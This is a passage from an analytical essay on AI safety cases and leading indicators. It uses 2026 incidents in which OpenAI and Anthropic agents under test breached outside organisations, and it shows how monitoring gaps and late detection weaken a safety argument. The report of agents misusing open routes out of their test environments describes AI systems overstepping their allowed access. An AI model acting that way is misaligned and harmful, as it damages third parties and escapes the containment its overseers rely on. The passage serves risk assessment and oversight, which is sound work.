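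For example, a company might claim that its cars notice a pedestrian too late no more than once per 100,000 kilometres. If the fleet drives 200,000 kilometres a month, the claim allows an average of two late detections a month. The company could set the limit at six. If the claim is true, chance alone will produce six or more in under 2 percent of months. If the real rate is three times higher, the indicator will reach the limit in about 55 percent of months and has a 91 percent chance of reaching it at least once within three months.

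An indicator would reveal the problem much sooner than an accident count because it uses near misses, and most late detections do not end in a collision. Setting an indicator also means deciding in advance what counts as bad news, which makes it harder for managers to explain an incident away.

The right limit depends on the claim. For the claim "agents under test cannot reach outside systems", the limit is one, since a single breach proves it false. A claim that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 has an open route to the internet can still hold after a breach, but the company has to count its runs and check them for open routes.

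An indicator also fails if nobody collects the data. Until Anthropic searched its records in July, an indicator based on reported breaches would have been zero. A better indicator might have been the number of test machines that could reach the internet, because staff can check that before an agent uses the connection.

OpenAI could use its 30-minute deadline as an indicator by publishing how often staff meet it. It could also publish how many planted violations the monitors detect. In its August post, the company promises more detail about the system but does not include either result.

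### Safety cases that change with the evidence

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context, so the argument can go out of date as soon as that context changes. In a dynamic safety case, the developer links each claim to its supporting data and keeps checking those data after approval. If an event contradicts a claim, staff or software can trace which larger claims depend on it, and somebody has to repair the argument or restrict the system.

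The table applies this to an invented safety case for testing AI agents. The events are real.

| Claim in the invented case | Recorded event | Consequence for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test cannot reach outside systems | OpenAI and Anthropic agents breached outside organisations | The claim is false; a new one needs evidence about how often a route is open |
| Monitoring covers every run with tools | OpenAI's monitoring covered only some of them | The claim fails until the coverage is complete |
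| Staff would soon notice a breach | Anthropic found breaches from April in July | Any argument that relies on a quick response fails too |
| Tests before wider use reveal the important failures | OpenAI's long-task model failed in new ways during internal use | The developer adds tests and relies less on this claim |

The incidents are useful here with little need for a probability estimate. A reader can see which sentence each one contradicts, and a developer who claimed that breaches could not happen can't defend that claim by pointing out that they are rare.

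Some researchers also want to attach probabilities to the claims. Murray and colleagues point out that an argument that depends on all of its claims then requires extremely high confidence in each. With ten independent claims at 95 percent, the probability that all are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If an incident reduces one of them to 50 percent, the total drops to 32 percent. This large drop reflects how fragile an argument with ten necessary claims is. Real claims are seldom independent, so the exact totals mean little.

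Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a developer that wants to prove a system safe has a reason to choose a narrow context, where proof is easier. Continuous updating does not solve this problem, because the safety case makes no claims about risks outside that context for an incident to contradict. The 2026 breaches, for example, would not have contradicted a safety case about customers' use of a chatbot, because they happened during tests. The Nimrod's safety case failed differently, because it listed the hazard but left it unrated. Linking that entry to reports of burst ducts could have forced a decision if somebody had been responsible for responding.

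Risk models can help find what the safety case leaves out. Murray and colleagues suggest using the models' results as evidence for the claim that a developer has identified all the key hazards. That claim should have its own indicator, such as the number of incidents that match no scenario in the model. A limit of one would be strict but reasonable for serious incidents.

### Can a developer set the breaches aside?

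Developers have two good arguments for giving the 2026 breaches little weight in an assessment of their products. They have changed the conditions that made the breaches possible, and the tests differed from ordinary use. Tests of hacking ability require an agent to attack something, which few customers ask it to do. A breach rate from such tests would far overstate the rate for a chatbot that helps people write letters.

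Nuclear plant owners could exclude old failures on much the same grounds, and sometimes they were right to. But a repair alone was not a good enough reason to exclude a failure, because almost every failure leads to a repair.

It helps to separate the two things that had to go wrong:

breach rate = probability that a route out is open × probability that the agent misuses it.

Suppose a route was open in 1 test run out of 100 and agents misused an open route 1 time in 50. The breach rate was therefore 1 in 5,000 runs. The developer then improves its isolation so that a route is open in only 1 run out of 10,000. If agents misuse open routes as often as before, the breach rate falls to 1 in 500,000 runs, making the tests a hundred times safer.

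The repair has not changed what the agents do when they find a route out. If the developer drops the incidents and assumes that agents would misuse a route 1 time in 1,000, it will calculate a rate of 1 in 10 million, which is 20 times too low. The developer should therefore stop counting the old breaches when it estimates how likely agents are to find a route, but still count them when it estimates how likely agents are to misuse one, until it has retrained and retested the agents.

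The developer also has to show that the repair worked. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 has an open route, it would have to inspect about 30,000 runs and find no open route in any of them. This is feasible for a company that tests at that scale. OpenAI says it is investing in automated, continuous attacks on its own boundaries. These could supply some of the evidence if it records both failed and successful attacks.

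How much weight test results deserve depends on whose risk the assessment covers. A hacking test is an unusual situation for customers, so an analyst assessing their risk can reasonably give its results a low weight. But the organisations that the agents broke into during testing suffered actual accidents. Developers run such tests routinely, so an assessment of the risk from developing AI should count those breaches in full and use the test runs as the measure of exposure.

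At present, the company that had an incident usually decides whether to leave it out of the assessment. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers to supply at least a basic risk model and outside evaluators to be free to challenge it. They also said that no organisation should both work for a developer and audit it, and suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it. To check the second probability above, an evaluator would also need records of runs in which an agent had an open route and did not use it. Incident reports will not include those runs, because they harmed nobody.
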